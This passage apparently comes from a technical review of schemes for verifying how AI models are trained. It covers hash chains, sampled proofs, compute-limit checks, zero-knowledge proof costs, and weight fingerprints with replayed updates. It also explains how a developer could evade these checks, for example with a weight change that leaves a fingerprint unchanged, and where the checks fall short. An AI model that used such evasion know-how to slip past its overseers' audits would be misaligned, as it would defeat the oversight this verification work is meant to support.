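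The chain of hashes doesn't solve this problem. As in VeriML, a developer could still swap in different weights between two steps, and only that one update would be false.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues support their blueprint by citing the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a long proof by reading it at a few random places. But the theorem requires the prover to write the proof in a special encoding that spreads any error over many places. The codes in FlashProve's commitments do something similar. The blueprint hashes the ordinary values without spreading out small errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

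Limits on computation are much easier to enforce, because breaking them requires a large deviation. The developer declares a maximum beforehand, and each proof adds that step's operations to a running total. If a developer secretly trains on twice the declared data, half of the examples are undeclared, and seven random checks of the inputs would expose this with 99% probability. For the same probability, training on ten times the declared data would take two checks to detect, and training on an extra 10% would take 49.

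Undeclared steps would also show up as extra traffic on the cables, and a larger model would not match the committed weights. The paper estimates that checking only the limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. These checks can't detect training in a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about.

### The cost of proving everything

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and co-authors estimated in a 2025 report on verifying international agreements that zero-knowledge proofs have an overhead of about 500,000 times the training computation, and warned that the proofs would reveal the model's architecture. The blueprint keeps the architecture in a private description, although an auditor can still infer the number of layers and the approximate size. Its overhead estimate of 2% to 10% is far lower mainly because it checks only samples, so the estimate doesn't show that a full proof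 has become practical.

A more optimistic estimate starts from FlashProve, which takes roughly 80 times as much processor time as the inference it proves. If a proof of training could match that ratio, proving Llama 3.1's training, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would take the equivalent of about 3 × 10²⁷. If the training cost $100 million, the proof would cost about $8 billion. At a ratio of 500,000, it would cost $50 trillion.

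No system has come close to a ratio of 80 for pretraining, and FlashProve reaches it only for integer arithmetic with fixed weights.

Proving the original floating-point calculation would be far harder. The run contains about 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-add pairs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume 90 equations for each pair and a million equations per second on each processor. At those rates, a full proof would take around 50 billion times as many processor-hours as they estimate for the training, so their design is feasible only if the auditor accepts a sample.

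### Fingerprints and replays

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks training without proving the arithmetic. Liu and Sharma consider proofs too slow and want a tool for machine-learning research, where reviewers lack the resources to repeat every large experiment. The system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update and reruns a random 1% of the updates on the developer's own machines. It adds these records to a signed chain that also contains hashes of the training data.

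The fingerprints make it harder to swap the weights between updates. To save time, the system combines the weights along a set of fixed directions and hashes the results instead of hashing every weight. If the weights are (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the combination is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Changing the second weight to 5 gives 5.8, which anyone can detect. Changing the weights to (3.8, 3.4) gives 5 again, so a check along this direction misses the change.

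Liu and Sharma prove that, when the directions are random, a change that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once. They also used gradient descent to look for harmful changes of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters. The fingerprint detected the changes they report, because even tiny rounding differences affected it. This is encouraging, but a cleverer attacker might find a harmful change that it misses.

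For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. In tests, it almost always caught developers who had added, removed or replaced enough training data to poison a model. The replays alone explain much of this high detection rate, though they have a 99% chance of missing a single false update.

A verifier can ask whether a particular text was in the training data, which would reveal whether a model had trained on the test questions. The developer can keep its training method private, but the verifier needs the model's initial state and normally its final weights, so the system doesn't suit a company that wants to hide them.

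It also depends on a program that runs on the developer's computer, takes the measurements and signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter it or forge its signatures. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could replace that assumption with cryptography, but the fast version doesn't use one. Researchers competing for a place on a public leaderboard might accept the risk, but a government checking a rival would have to assume that the rival's best engineers would try to break the program.
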